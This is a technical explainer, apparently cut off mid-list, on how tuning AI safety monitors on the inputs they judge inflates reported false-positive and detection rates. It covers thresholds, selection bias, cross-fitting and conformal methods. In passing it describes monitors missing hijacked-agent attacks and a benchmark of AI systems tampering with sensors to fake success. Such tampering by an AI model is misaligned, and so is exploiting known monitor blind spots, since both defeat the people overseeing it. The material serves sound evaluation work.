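# Tuning safety monitors on the inputs they judge: how far it inflates measured reliability

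## What it means to tune a monitor on the inputs it judges

A safety monitor is a program that scores the inputs or outputs of another system and flags those that appear harmful or abnormal. Online platforms use monitors to find abusive posts. AI companies use them to catch requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, and to detect when an AI agent has started following an attacker's orders. A monitor may be a classifier trained on labelled examples, an anomaly detector that flags whatever differs from the rest, a language model with grading instructions, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a larger model. Nearly all monitors produce a numerical score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which that score triggers a response. They can choose it using separate data or the same inputs the monitor will judge. Using the same inputs can make the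 monitor look more reliable, and that gain may or may not hold on new inputs.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot, and its monitor has given each of today's 10,000 messages a score between 0 and 1. A hundred of the messages are harmful, but the company doesn't know which ones or how many. The monitor flags messages that score above a threshold, and the company's reviewers can read 200 messages a day. The company could set the threshold at the score that the top 2% of last month's messages exceeded, which might flag 150 messages today, or 260. Or it could set the threshold just below today's 200th-highest score, which flags 200 messages whatever the scores are.

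### The figures in the case

Suppose those 200 flagged messages include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Prevalence is the share of all messages that are harmful, here 1%. The alarm rate is the share of all messages that the monitor flags, here 2%. The detection rate, often called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful messages that it flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 120 out of 9,900, or 1.2%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here only 40%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, here 0.53.

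Precision changes with prevalence even when the monitor stays the same. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, gives precision as πd / (πd + (1 − π)f), where π is prevalence, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. If only 10 of the 10,000 messages were harmful, the same two rates would produce 8 correct flags and about 121 wrong ones, a precision of 6%. Precision measured on a test set that is half harmful doesn't show this effect, so *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-moderation service, also reports precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. Precision also depends on the kind of harmless input. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector produced about twelve false alerts for every true one at 2% prevalence, with a threshold aimed at catching 80% of attacks.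 Its precision was 0.117 when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 0.039 when they all resembled attacks.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful message scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5. Today's messages form 990,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the monitor ranks 940,500 of them correctly. Tuning can therefore raise AUROC only by changing the scores, not by moving the threshold. But operators have to act at some threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 that, at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, detected none of the 38 cases in which an AI agent had carried out an attacker's planted instructions.

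Setting the threshold to meet a target error rate is called calibration. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines it for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores on a set C of harmless prompts, where α is the chosen false-positive budget. With 5,000 harmless messages from last month and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the score that 50 of them exceed. Setting the threshold by sorting today's messages is cruder. It fixes the alarm rate, but the false-positive rate is unknown because nobody yet knows which messages are harmless. When harm is rare, the two rates are close, because the false-positive rate of any monitor better than chance is below the alarm rate by at most the prevalence of harmful messages.

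Calibration has a second meaning, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A monitor is well calibrated in this sense if, of 50 messages that score about 0.7, about 35 are harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy (*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, 2026). A monitor with a low calibration error is not necessarily a good one. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, the error ranged from 0.127 to 0.368, and the model with the lowest error missed the largest share of harmful items.

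### Vapnik's idea

If the company sets its threshold using last month's messages, it follows an inductive protocol, which means it fixes every part of the monitor before running it on the messages used to evaluate it. If it sorts today's messages to set the threshold, the protocol is transductive, because part of the monitor, in this case only the threshold, comes from the messages being judged.

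The distinction goes back to Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, who worked on the idea in the 1970s and gave it its present name in the mid-1990s. A set of cases is usually classified by learning a general rule from examples and then applying it. Vapnik (2006), in *Noninductive Methods of Inference*, objects that learning a rule for all possible cases is harder than necessary if only these cases matter. His learner receives some labelled examples and a list of unlabelled test cases, and has to label that list with as few errors as possible. Two rules that agree on every example and every test case count as one rule, however much they differ elsewhere. Because the list is finite, this leaves a finite number of candidates to choose from. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013), in *Learning by Transduction*, call this approach "inference from particular to particular".

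Transductive methods are not always more accurate than inductive ones. Vapnik reports a drug-discovery task with 1,909 training molecules and 634 test molecules, on which a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, reached 74.5% accuracy with inductive training and 82.3% when it also used the unlabelled test molecules. But on 100 handwritten digits, the transductive method of Gammerman and colleagues made five errors and the ordinary support vector machine made one, though they had designed their method to state its confidence, not to minimise errors.

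Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, suggest that transductive methods may do better simply because they have more unlabelled data, which inductive methods could also use, rather than because they solve an easier problem. They found ample evidence that the extra data helps but knew of none that isolated the effect of solving an easier problem. Their own benchmark showed no systematic advantage for transductive methods. If they are right, a monitor would gain about as much from another set of unlabelled messages as from the batch it has to judge, provided both come from the same source.

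Vapnik's own chapter in that book describes an exception. The same person writes all the digits of a handwritten postal code, so reading them together makes each one easier to recognize. A batch of messages can have a similar structure. If one attacker sends sixty variants of a request in an afternoon, the other variants may help a monitor recognize each one in a way that no message from last month could.

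### What the tuner sees, and how near the data lie

Vapnik's learner sees the test cases and never their answers. People who tune monitors sometimes see more.

A tuner can do a lot with the inputs alone. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) studies AI systems that make sensors falsely report success. The scores of the apparent successes form two overlapping humps, one for real successes and one for fakes. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each hump, without labels, and used the fit to set a threshold meant to let 5% of the fakes through. It let through 3.8% with one detector and 3.5% with another. This kind of access has long been common in anomaly detection. For *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025), the researchers had to rework seven classic detectors to compare every method under an inductive protocol,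 which withholds the test inputs during fitting.

Knowing the prevalence as well can raise F1 slightly. If the company learns from an audit that 1% of today's messages are harmful, it can flag the top 100 instead of the top 200. The number of flags then equals the number of harmful messages, so precision, detection rate and F1 are equal. If 55 of those 100 are harmful, F1 is 0.55, compared with 0.53 before. Vapnik's transductive classifier uses a related constraint, that the two classes occur among the test cases in about the same proportion as in the training examples.

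With the labels, the company can try every threshold and keep the one with the best F1. Suppose that, by luck, 13 of the 30 messages ranked 101st to 130th are harmful. Flagging the top 130 then catches 68 harmful messages, and F1 rises to 0.59. This is test-label selection, which means choosing a threshold, a setting or a model version by its score on the labelled test set. Vapnik's transduction does not include it. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), on anomaly detection in graphs, calls results that depend on test-label selection "oracle" results.

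Tuning data also vary in how close they are to the judged data. They may be the same batch, a disjoint sample of the same deployment population, or data from somewhere else. The deployment population is the source of live inputs, and any batch is one sample from it. Last month's messages are a sample of the same population as this month's only if the users, the attackers and the product have not changed. Statisticians call the two months exchangeable if shuffling messages between them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Often they are not exchangeable, and even two collections of ordinary chat can differ. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of 10,000 real user messages from one public collection flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another.

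The company can set its threshold in nine ways, depending on what the tuner sees and how close the data are to the inputs the monitor judges. Only the ways under "Today's batch" are transductive.

| The tuner sees | Today's batch | A separate sample of the same population | Another population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs alone | Flag today's top 200 | Use the score that 2% of the sample exceeds | Use the score that 2% of a public chat collection exceeds |
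| Inputs and prevalence | Flag today's top 100, because an audit found 1% harmful | Use the score that flags as large a share of the sample as an audit found harmful | Do the same with a public collection of known prevalence |
| Labels | Keep the threshold with the best F1 today | Keep the threshold with the best F1 on the sample | Keep the threshold with the best F1 on a public benchmark |

Using the same labels to pick a threshold and then to grade it is circular, so it is ordinary good practice to pick the threshold with labels from a separate sample. Some developers separate the data more than they have to. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds on prompts from a different distribution than their test prompts, to avoid optimising the thresholds for the test distribution.

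A monitor's score depends on how similar its tuning data is to the inputs it is scored on, even if none of those inputs were used for tuning. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares two ways of fitting a detector of unfamiliar inputs. The first fits the detector on half of a dataset and tests it on the other half. The second fits it on all the other datasets and tests it on the same rows. The paper calls the gap between the two scores inflation. More broadly, inflation is the reported score minus the same procedure's score on unseen inputs, and its size depends on whether those inputs come from the same population as the tuning data or a new one.

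### This batch or the next one

A reliability figure can describe how well the monitor judged the current batch of inputs or predict how well it will judge the next. *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (Yang, 2026) formalizes this distinction. The transductive objective is the average loss over the observed test inputs, (1/k) Σ L(f(x), y) for a batch of k. The inductive objective is the expected loss on future observations, E[L(f(x), y)]. In both, f is the monitor and L is the penalty for a wrong verdict on an input x whose true label is y.

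Suppose a court orders the company to search an archive of 10,000 messages once, so that only the results on that archive matter. If the company flags the top 200 messages and a later check shows that they include 80 of the 100 harmful ones, it caught 80% of the harmful messages. That figure is accurate even though the threshold was set using the archive itself. Vapnik's 82.3% is likewise a result for 634 particular molecules.

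For the live chatbot, the next batch matters more, because a company that already knows which of today's messages are harmful does not need a monitor to find them. A gain that was real on today's batch can vanish on the next. The threshold that the company chose with today's labels gave an F1 of 0.59. Tomorrow's batch also has 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. The same threshold again flags 130, but the lucky run of 13 does not recur, so it catches only 63 harmful messages and F1 falls to 0.55. Today's figure was therefore inflated by about 0.04 as an estimate for new inputs from the same population. How large this gap should be for a given number of messages and thresholds is a question for theory.

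Tuning on the inputs alone is less clear-cut. The company can sort each day's messages by score and flag the top 2%, which keeps the alarm rate at 2% indefinitely. It is then using a sorting procedure, which should be tested on many new batches. The procedure also requires waiting for each batch to come in. A monitor that must block a message before the chatbot replies cannot wait, so it needs a threshold set in advance. An alarm rate of exactly 2% on the batch used to set that threshold is no evidence of what the rate will be the next day.

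### Why safety monitors invite the practice

Harmful cases are scarce. The production system in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refuses 0.05% of traffic, or five in every 10,000 messages. A team with a few dozen real attacks will be reluctant to set half of them aside for choosing a threshold, and will be tempted to use all of them both to choose the threshold and to measure the monitor's reliability. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) notes that deployment often requires false-positive rates below 1%, so the threshold also has to be set where there is the least data.

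Test sets also represent live traffic poorly. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for Polish, contrasts two test sets, in which 43.7% and 100% of the examples are harmful, with real user traffic, on which an existing guard model raises an alert 2.83% of the time. The ranking of systems on such test sets does not carry over to live use. This gives operators a good reason to tune on live messages, and the most recent of these are usually the ones waiting to be judged.

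Vapnik describes a task even narrower than transduction, in which one picks the k candidates most likely to belong to a class, such as promising drugs or suspected terrorists, and leaves the borderline cases alone. A company that can review only 200 messages a day faces the same task, and flagging the 200 highest-scoring messages is a sensible way to do it. But this rule guarantees only the workload, and on a day with 400 harmful messages it misses at least half of them, however good the scores are.

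## Theory: thresholds and model choices made on the reported data

A company that tunes its monitor on the same messages it uses to measure error rates will report rates that are too low. In simple cases, the size of this bias can be calculated with basic probability. Setting a threshold on harmless messages understates the false-positive rate by less than one message's share of the sample, which is negligible at a 5% target but serious at 0.1%. Choosing the best of several monitors by their scores on labelled messages can bias the results much more, depending on how many monitors are compared and how noisy their scores are.

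### A threshold set on harmless messages

Suppose the company has n messages that it knows to be harmless. It sets the threshold at the k-th largest of their scores and flags any message that scores strictly above it. This flags k − 1 of the n messages, so the company reports a false-positive rate of (k − 1)/n.

Suppose a new harmless message arrives from the same source. If its score and the n old ones are exchangeable, and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. It exceeds the threshold exactly when it ranks among the top k, so the chance of a false alarm is k/(n + 1).

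The gap between the two rates is (n + 1 − k)/(n(n + 1)), which is always less than 1/n. As a proportion of the reported rate, it is roughly 1/(k − 1), where k − 1 is the number of false positives in the sample. The report is therefore more misleading when fewer harmless messages score above the threshold, and strict targets leave very few of them.

The rate k/(n + 1) is an average over all the samples the company might have drawn, and the true rate for any one threshold may be higher or lower. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg, 2021) derives the spread for fault detectors in industrial control systems. Applying F, the true cumulative distribution function of harmless scores, to each score gives a uniform random number between 0 and 1, whatever shape F has. Sorted uniform numbers follow Beta distributions, so the true false-positive rate at the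 k-th largest score follows Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with mean k/(n + 1) and variance k(n + 1 − k)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)). As *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out, the average requires only that the scores be exchangeable, but the Beta distribution also requires them to be independent draws from one distribution.

| Harmless messages | Number above the threshold | Reported rate | Expected rate on new messages | Standard deviation |
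|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 5.5% | 1.6 points |
| 5,000 | 50 | 1.0% | 1.02% | 0.14 points |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.03 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.14 points |

With 200 messages and a 5% target, k is 11. The company reports 5.0% but should expect 11/201, or 5.5%, give or take 1.6 points. The bias of about 0.5 points is less than a third of the sampling error. With 1,000 messages and a 0.1% target, k is 2, and the expected rate is 2/1,001, about twice what the company reports. On ten million harmless messages a day, the monitor would raise about 20,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

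This bias depends on where the threshold sits between two neighboring scores, which reports seldom mention. In the first case, any threshold between the 11th-largest and the 10th-largest score flags the same ten messages, so the reported rate is 5.0%. But the expected rate on new messages falls from 11/201 at the bottom of that gap to 10/201, just under 5.0%, at the top. A company that wants to catch as many harmful messages as possible will choose the bottom. Choosing the top removes the bias, but the monitor then misses any harmful messages that score inside the gap. At strict targets it can miss many, because the highest few scores often lie far apart.

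Moving the threshold does not remove the spread in the true rate. *FARE* (2026), a method for catching bait-and-switch image generators, targets a rate of 0.1% by setting the threshold at the tenth-largest of 10,000 scores. The true rate averages 0.1%, but its 95% range is 0.048% to 0.171%.

A separate sample of 1,000 harmless messages would not give a better threshold either, because the threshold's true false-alarm rate would have the same average and the same spread. The separate sample would improve the report, because the company could then count false alarms on messages that had no part in setting the threshold. On average, it would find a rate of about 0.2%.

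If the company sets the threshold on harmless messages alone, the share of harmful messages above it is a fair estimate of the detection rate at that threshold, because the harmful messages had no influence on the choice. But a claim such as "80% detection at 0.1% false positives" is misleading if the threshold's real false-positive rate is 0.2%. Researchers report such pairs of figures whenever they read a detection rate off a test-set curve at a fixed false-positive rate. Chen, Kur and colleagues (*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, 2026) report detection at 5% false positives for detectors that learn only from safe inputs, and they state that their experiments had no separate threshold-calibration step. At 5%, the resulting bias is trivial if the test set has a few thousand harmless inputs.

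### How many harmless examples a guarantee needs

Beyond a correct average, an operator may want 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate of its chosen threshold is no higher than a target α.

The most cautious threshold the data can supply is the highest score among m harmless examples. Its true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if all m examples missed the top α of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, so m must be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − α), or roughly 3/α. Deng (2026) tabulates the required sample sizes in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*: 59 examples for a 5% target, 299 for 1%, 598 for 0.5% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With only 150 examples, even the highest score gives no more than 78% confidence that the false-alarm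 rate is at most 1%.

These are minimums, and a larger sample lets the company catch more attacks by lowering the threshold. With 299 examples and the threshold at the highest score, the true false-alarm rate averages 1/300, a third of what the company was willing to tolerate. With 473 examples, the company can use the second-highest score and keep the same guarantee. In general, it can use the k-th highest score, where k is the largest number that a binomial count with m trials and probability α has at least a 95% chance of reaching. Deng proves that the guarantee holds even with tied scores, which are common when a language model grades on a ten-point scale, if the monitor flags only scores strictly above the threshold.

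Deng applied this to photographs of manufactured parts, using 150 defect-free images and a 10% target, which puts the threshold at the ninth-highest score. The formula k/(m + 1) predicts an average false-alarm rate of 6.0%. On separate defect-free images, the average rates for nine combinations of detector and imaging method ranged from 4.8% to 6.8%. On a second dataset, one of six thresholds had a measured rate of 12.3%, above the target. This can happen because the guarantee covers only 95% of calibration samples, and an operator's single sample may be among the other 5%.

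The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a looser but more general guarantee. It bounds the largest gap, across all thresholds, between the share of a sample above the threshold and the true share. For a sample of size m, this gap exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). Chen and colleagues use the inequality to show that a threshold with a nominal rate of q has, with confidence 1 − δ, a true rate of at most q + √(log(2/δ)/(2m)). The added term doesn't shrink as the target gets stricter, so strict targets require very large samples. The last column below gives the smallest m for which the added term alone is no larger than the target.

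| Target rate, with 95% confidence | Examples needed, order statistics | Examples needed, Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 738 |
| 1% | 299 | 18,445 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 73,778 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,844,440 |

The order-statistic guarantee applies to one rank that the company fixes before it sees the scores. If the company picks a threshold after seeing the whole curve, that guarantee no longer holds, but the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz bound does because it covers every threshold at once. At the 0.1% target, committing to a rank in advance reduces the data needed by a factor of more than 600.

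Three thousand harmless messages may seem few for a chatbot with millions of users, but someone has to check that they are harmless. Leaving them unchecked causes a separate bias.

### The best of several monitors

With labels, the company can compare monitors as well as thresholds. Suppose it has K equally good versions of a monitor and measures each one with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The version with the highest score is then the one with the most positive error. If the errors are independent, its score is too high by 0.85σ on average for three versions, 1.5σ for ten and 2.5σ for a hundred.

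Suppose every version catches 80% of harmful messages in the long run, and the test set contains 100 harmful messages. Then σ is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. The best of ten versions will appear to catch about 86%, and the best of a hundred about 90%, but each will catch about 80% of new harmful messages from the same source.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed the effect on data with nothing to learn. They generated sets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features each and assigned half the samples to each of two classes, so no classifier could do better than 50% error. Then they tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation, which trains on part of the data, tests on the rest and repeats until every sample has been tested. The cross-validated error at the best setting averaged 37.8% for one classifier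 and 41.7% for the other, but both had 50% error on 20,000 fresh samples.

Their explanation needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Suppose K settings are equally good, their errors are independent, and each setting is as likely to look better than it is as to look worse. The chance that the best-looking one looks better than it is is then 1 − (1/2)^K, or 99.9% for ten settings.

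The bias is usually smaller than these formulas give, because a company normally scores all its versions on the same messages. If those harmful messages happen to be easy to recognize, every version's score rises, which doesn't affect which version is chosen. Only chance differences between versions add to the bias. If the errors in any two versions' scores have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75 the bias halves, and the best of ten versions would appear to catch 83% of harmful messages instead of 86%.

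Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, tested eight configurations of one language model with a budget of 64 exam questions. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's reported accuracy was 3.1 points too high. When each configuration got its own eight questions, it was 18.9 points too high, partly because a test of eight questions is much noisier than one of 64. They also proved upper bounds on the bias that hold whatever the shape of the error distribution. For ten versions whose errors have the same standard deviation σ, the bias can't exceed 2.1σ if the errors are independent, or 2.8σ if they are uncorrelated or positively correlated.

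A small bias can still decide a comparison. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, audited their own program for automated model selection, which had tried dozens of models per dataset and reported the best test score. The resulting bias reached only 0.27 accuracy points, about a fifth of the textbook bound σ√(2 ln K). But the program's median lead over its better rival in the original benchmark was 0.10 points. When they rescored one set of searches and changed only the selection rule, the program won 32.7% of the datasets instead of 37.5%.

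Real differences between the versions also reduce the bias, because part of the winner's lead is then real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the overstatement as (1 − h²)sκ, where s is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of K standard normal draws. If real differences vary as much as the noise does, the best of ten versions is overstated by 1.1σ, compared with 1.5σ when there are no real differences. It is also 1.1σ better than the average version. Choosing the top scorer is therefore sensible, but reporting the score it was chosen on overstates its performance.

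A batch of 10,000 messages offers thousands of possible thresholds, but neighbouring thresholds flag nearly the same messages, so their errors are strongly correlated. Trying every threshold therefore inflates the best score far less than trying as many unrelated monitors. In the chatbot example, choosing the threshold with the best F1 inflated F1 by 0.04. With 100 harmful messages and 130 flags, the standard error of F1 is about 0.036, so the inflation was little more than one standard error. With four times as many messages of each kind, the standard error would halve, and the inflation would roughly halve too.

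Searching too hard on a small batch can make a monitor worse as well as overstate its score. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tracked a classifier while an optimizer adjusted its settings to lower a cross-validated error. That error kept falling, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because by then the optimizer was fitting accidents of the sample. They explain that scores vary by chance and selection favors settings that scored well partly by luck, so it makes little difference that each score is unbiased on its own.

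They also compared two ways of evaluating a classifier with only two settings to tune. One tuned the settings once on all the data before running cross-validation. The other retuned them in each round without using that round's test cases. Tuning on all the data gave a lower error estimate on all thirteen benchmarks, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, which is often as large as the difference between competing algorithms. In a related test, the bias was greatest for the least reliable selection methods, so comparing two monitors under the same flawed protocol doesn't cancel the bias.

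### Splitting the batch and swapping the halves

The company can avoid this inflation without collecting more data. It splits the labelled batch at random into halves A and B, tunes the monitor on A and scores it on B, then tunes it again from scratch on B and scores it on A. It then averages the two results, a method statisticians call cross-fitting. Every message counts towards the score, and no message influences the threshold or the choice of version used to judge it.

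Varma and Simon tested nested cross-validation, which holds out one sample at a time and repeats all the tuning on the others. On their random data, it gave an average error of 54.2%, when the true error was 50%. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* likewise found that models did no better than chance on random data, at any sample size, when nested cross-validation or a plain train/test split kept the tuning data separate from the test data.

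The remaining error usually makes the monitor look worse than it is, because each tuning run has less data than the final monitor will have. In the example with 200 harmless messages and a 5% target, each half has 100 messages, of which five exceed the threshold, so the expected false-alarm rate on the other half is 6/101, or 5.9%. The final threshold, set on all 200, has an expected rate of 5.5%. If the company splits the data into ten parts, it tunes on 180 messages at a time and the estimate falls to 5.5%. At a 0.1% target, splitting doesn't solve the problem of having too little data. Half of 1,000 messages is 500, and the strictest threshold that can be set from those still has an expected rate of 0.2%.

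The estimate describes a tuning procedure, because A and B will generally lead to different thresholds and perhaps to different versions of the monitor. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes this point about cross-validation in medicine, where the error rate describes the method of building models, and doctors then use a model built by that method from all the data. For a company that retunes its monitor every week, measuring the procedure may be more useful anyway than measuring any one version of the monitor.

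The protection covers only the steps that the company repeats inside each half. If an engineer rewrites the grading instructions after reading the whole batch, and only then splits it to set the threshold, the instructions are already fitted to the test messages. The reported score also tends to be inflated if the company runs the swap on twenty designs and reports the best, because it is choosing among twenty noisy scores. To get an unbiased figure for the winner, it would need a further batch or another layer of splitting.

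Even with a flawless split, both halves of the data come from the same days, users and attackers, so the estimate applies only to other messages from that source. If attackers change their methods next month, neither half will contain examples of the new methods.

Dependence between messages can make a threshold miss its intended false-positive rate even when the source stays the same. Umsonst and colleagues simulated a detector whose output at each moment depends on the previous one. They used a sample size that should have kept the false-positive rate between 4% and 6% in 95% of trials. It did when the scores were independent, but with dependent scores 34.1% of the thresholds fell outside that range, because consecutive scores repeat much of the same information, which made the sample effectively much smaller. On a laboratory heating system with the same kind of detector, they drew the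 calibration scores at random from the whole run instead of from a continuous stretch, and the share outside the range fell to 4.6%. But the test scores came from the rest of the same run, so the result is only weak evidence of how the thresholds would perform on another day.

A random split of chatbot messages has the same limitation. If one attacker sends sixty variants of a request, about thirty land in each half. A monitor tuned on one half then detects the variants in the other half because they are so similar, and its high detection rate won't carry over to new attackers. The company should keep all messages from one attacker, account or conversation in the same half. The effective sample size is then the number of attackers, which may be very small.

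## Theory: using the inputs without their labels

Processing a whole dataset before splitting it can bias the test results even if the processing ignores the labels, though many researchers assume it is safe. For example, the chatbot company might rescale every feature of its messages to a common range, or drop the features that hardly vary, and only then divide the messages into a tuning half and a test half. A test message that helped to set the scale is no longer equivalent to a new one. The resulting bias can make a monitor look worse as well as better. Some methods use the unlabelled test messages heavily and still keep a proven limit on false alarms.

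### Preprocessing the pooled data

*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, makes this assumption. It lets researchers select the 1,000 most variable features across all their samples before cross-validation, on the grounds that a step without labels "does not give the predictors an unfair advantage". Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, show that this advice can fail. They also searched the journal *Science* for papers from January 2017 to July 2018 that used cross-validated prediction. Seven of the 20 they found had preprocessed the full dataset before cross-validation, though they caution that most of the papers were far from their expertise.

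In their setup, a preprocessing procedure uses the inputs of n training examples and m validation examples, without labels, to produce a transformation T. A learning algorithm then fits a predictor f to the transformed training examples. They define the bias as E[e_val − e_gen], where e_val is the average loss on the validation examples and e_gen is the expected loss of the same f and T on a new example from the same population. A positive bias makes the predictor look worse than it is, and a negative bias inflates its reported reliability.

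Nearly all preprocessing ignores the order of the inputs. For any such procedure, Moscovich and Rosset prove that the bias equals E[ℓ(y′, f(T(x′))) − ℓ(y, f(T(x)))], where ℓ is the loss, x′ is one validation input with label y′, and x is a new input with label y. The bias is therefore the average loss on an input that helped to choose the transformation T, minus the average loss on one that did not. Averaging over more validation inputs doesn't remove that difference. In all their examples, the bias was roughly similar in size whether they held out one data point or half the data.

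In their main example, each input has 100 features, and the outcome is a randomly weighted sum of them all. Four of the features vary four times as much as the rest. The procedure keeps the eight features with the highest variance in the pooled data and fits a linear regression to the training examples. Averaged over a million simulated runs at each training size from 15 to 45, the validation error was higher than the true error. With 20 to 25 training examples, the regression was better than a rule that always guesses zero but looked worse, so a researcher who trusted the validation error would have rejected the better predictor.

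A simplified version with one selected feature shows where the bias comes from. A feature can have the highest variance partly because the validation input has an extreme value on it. The regression's estimate of the feature's weight always has some error, which the extreme value magnifies. A new input usually has a more ordinary value, so the prediction error is smaller. The bias vanishes as the training set grows. With n fixed and the number of features p growing, the bias approaches p/n, so it grows without limit. But the variance of the outcome also grows with p, and the bias is only about 1/n of that variance.

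Grouping rare categories can produce the opposite bias. Suppose there are 20 equally common categories, each with its own fixed outcome, and the data consist of 20 training examples and one validation example. The procedure labels a category "rare" if it occurs fewer than twice among these 21 examples, and the predictor guesses zero for rare categories. The validation example counts towards its own category, so that category needs only one training example to avoid being labelled rare. A new example isn't counted, so its category must already occur twice among the 21. On a scale where always guessing zero has an error of 1, the formulas in the paper give an error of 0.36 in validation and 0.72 on new examples. With a higher cutoff for rarity, changing the noise level or the number of validation examples could reverse the sign of the bias.

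The bias has no general limit. Moscovich and Rosset construct a transformation that leaves every input in the dataset unchanged and maps all other inputs to a single point. In their example, the validation error is zero, but on new inputs the predictor can do no better than a constant guess. The bias is much smaller in practical procedures and usually disappears with enough data. A simple remedy is to learn the transformation from the training half alone and then apply it to both halves.

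### Treating harmless and test messages alike

Using the test inputs can also make a comparison fairer. Suppose an anomaly detector scores each message by its distance from the average message. Four harmless messages have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some feature, and a new message has the value 10. The harmless messages average 2.5, so the new one is 7.5 away, and none of the others is more than 1.5 away. This comparison is slightly unfair to the new message, because only the harmless ones were used to compute the average, which puts it closer to them. If the detector averages all five messages instead, the average is 4 and the distances are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 6. The new message now looks less extreme, but all five have the same influence on the average. So if the new message were harmless and exchangeable with the others, its distance would be equally likely to take any of the five ranks.

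This is the idea of full conformal prediction. For each new message, the company adds it to the harmless ones, fits the scoring rule to the whole set without marking which message is new, and scores every message. The p-value is the share of messages, including the new one, that score at least as high as the new one. Here it is 1/5, or 0.2, the lowest value that four harmless messages allow. A harmless message gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, so flagging at that level keeps the expected false-positive rate at or below 5%.

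Refitting the rule for every message takes a lot of computation. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies a version that takes less. It fits the rule once, to one set of harmless messages, and compares each new message's score with the scores of a second harmless set, the calibration set. If c of the n calibration messages score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(n + 1). With 99 calibration messages, two of which score higher, it is 3/100, or 0.03. This amounts to setting a threshold by rank on separate harmless messages, so the guarantee again holds only on average over calibration sets.

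All the p-values in a batch depend on the same calibration set, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. This matters if the company wants to test whether a batch contains any attack, because Fisher's combination test, a classical way to pool p-values, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues prove that when a large batch has three times as many messages as the calibration set, a Fisher test designed to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean batches raises one on 20.5%.

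They also prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still limits the false discovery rate when the calibration set is shared. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are wrong, counted as zero when there are no flags, so it is roughly one minus precision. For a target α and a batch of m messages, the procedure finds the largest k for which at least k messages have p-values of αk/m or less, and flags those messages.

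Suppose the target is 20% and the batch has ten messages, with p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and seven values above 0.20. The cutoff is 0.02 for one flag, 0.04 for two, 0.06 for three, and so on up to 0.20 for ten. Three messages fall below 0.06, and no larger group falls below its own cutoff, so the company flags three. If the two most suspicious messages had been ordinary, the message at 0.05 would not have been flagged, because the cutoff for a single flag is 0.02.

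Large batches need many calibration messages, because with n calibration messages no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1). With 10,000 messages and a 10% target, flagging 80 messages requires p-values of 0.0008 or less, which takes at least 1,249 calibration messages. Flagging a single attack takes at least 99,999 calibration messages.

### Learning what today's attacks look like

In the method of Bates and colleagues, the scoring rule learns only from harmless messages. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, present a method called AdaDetect that also learns from the batch. It has four steps:

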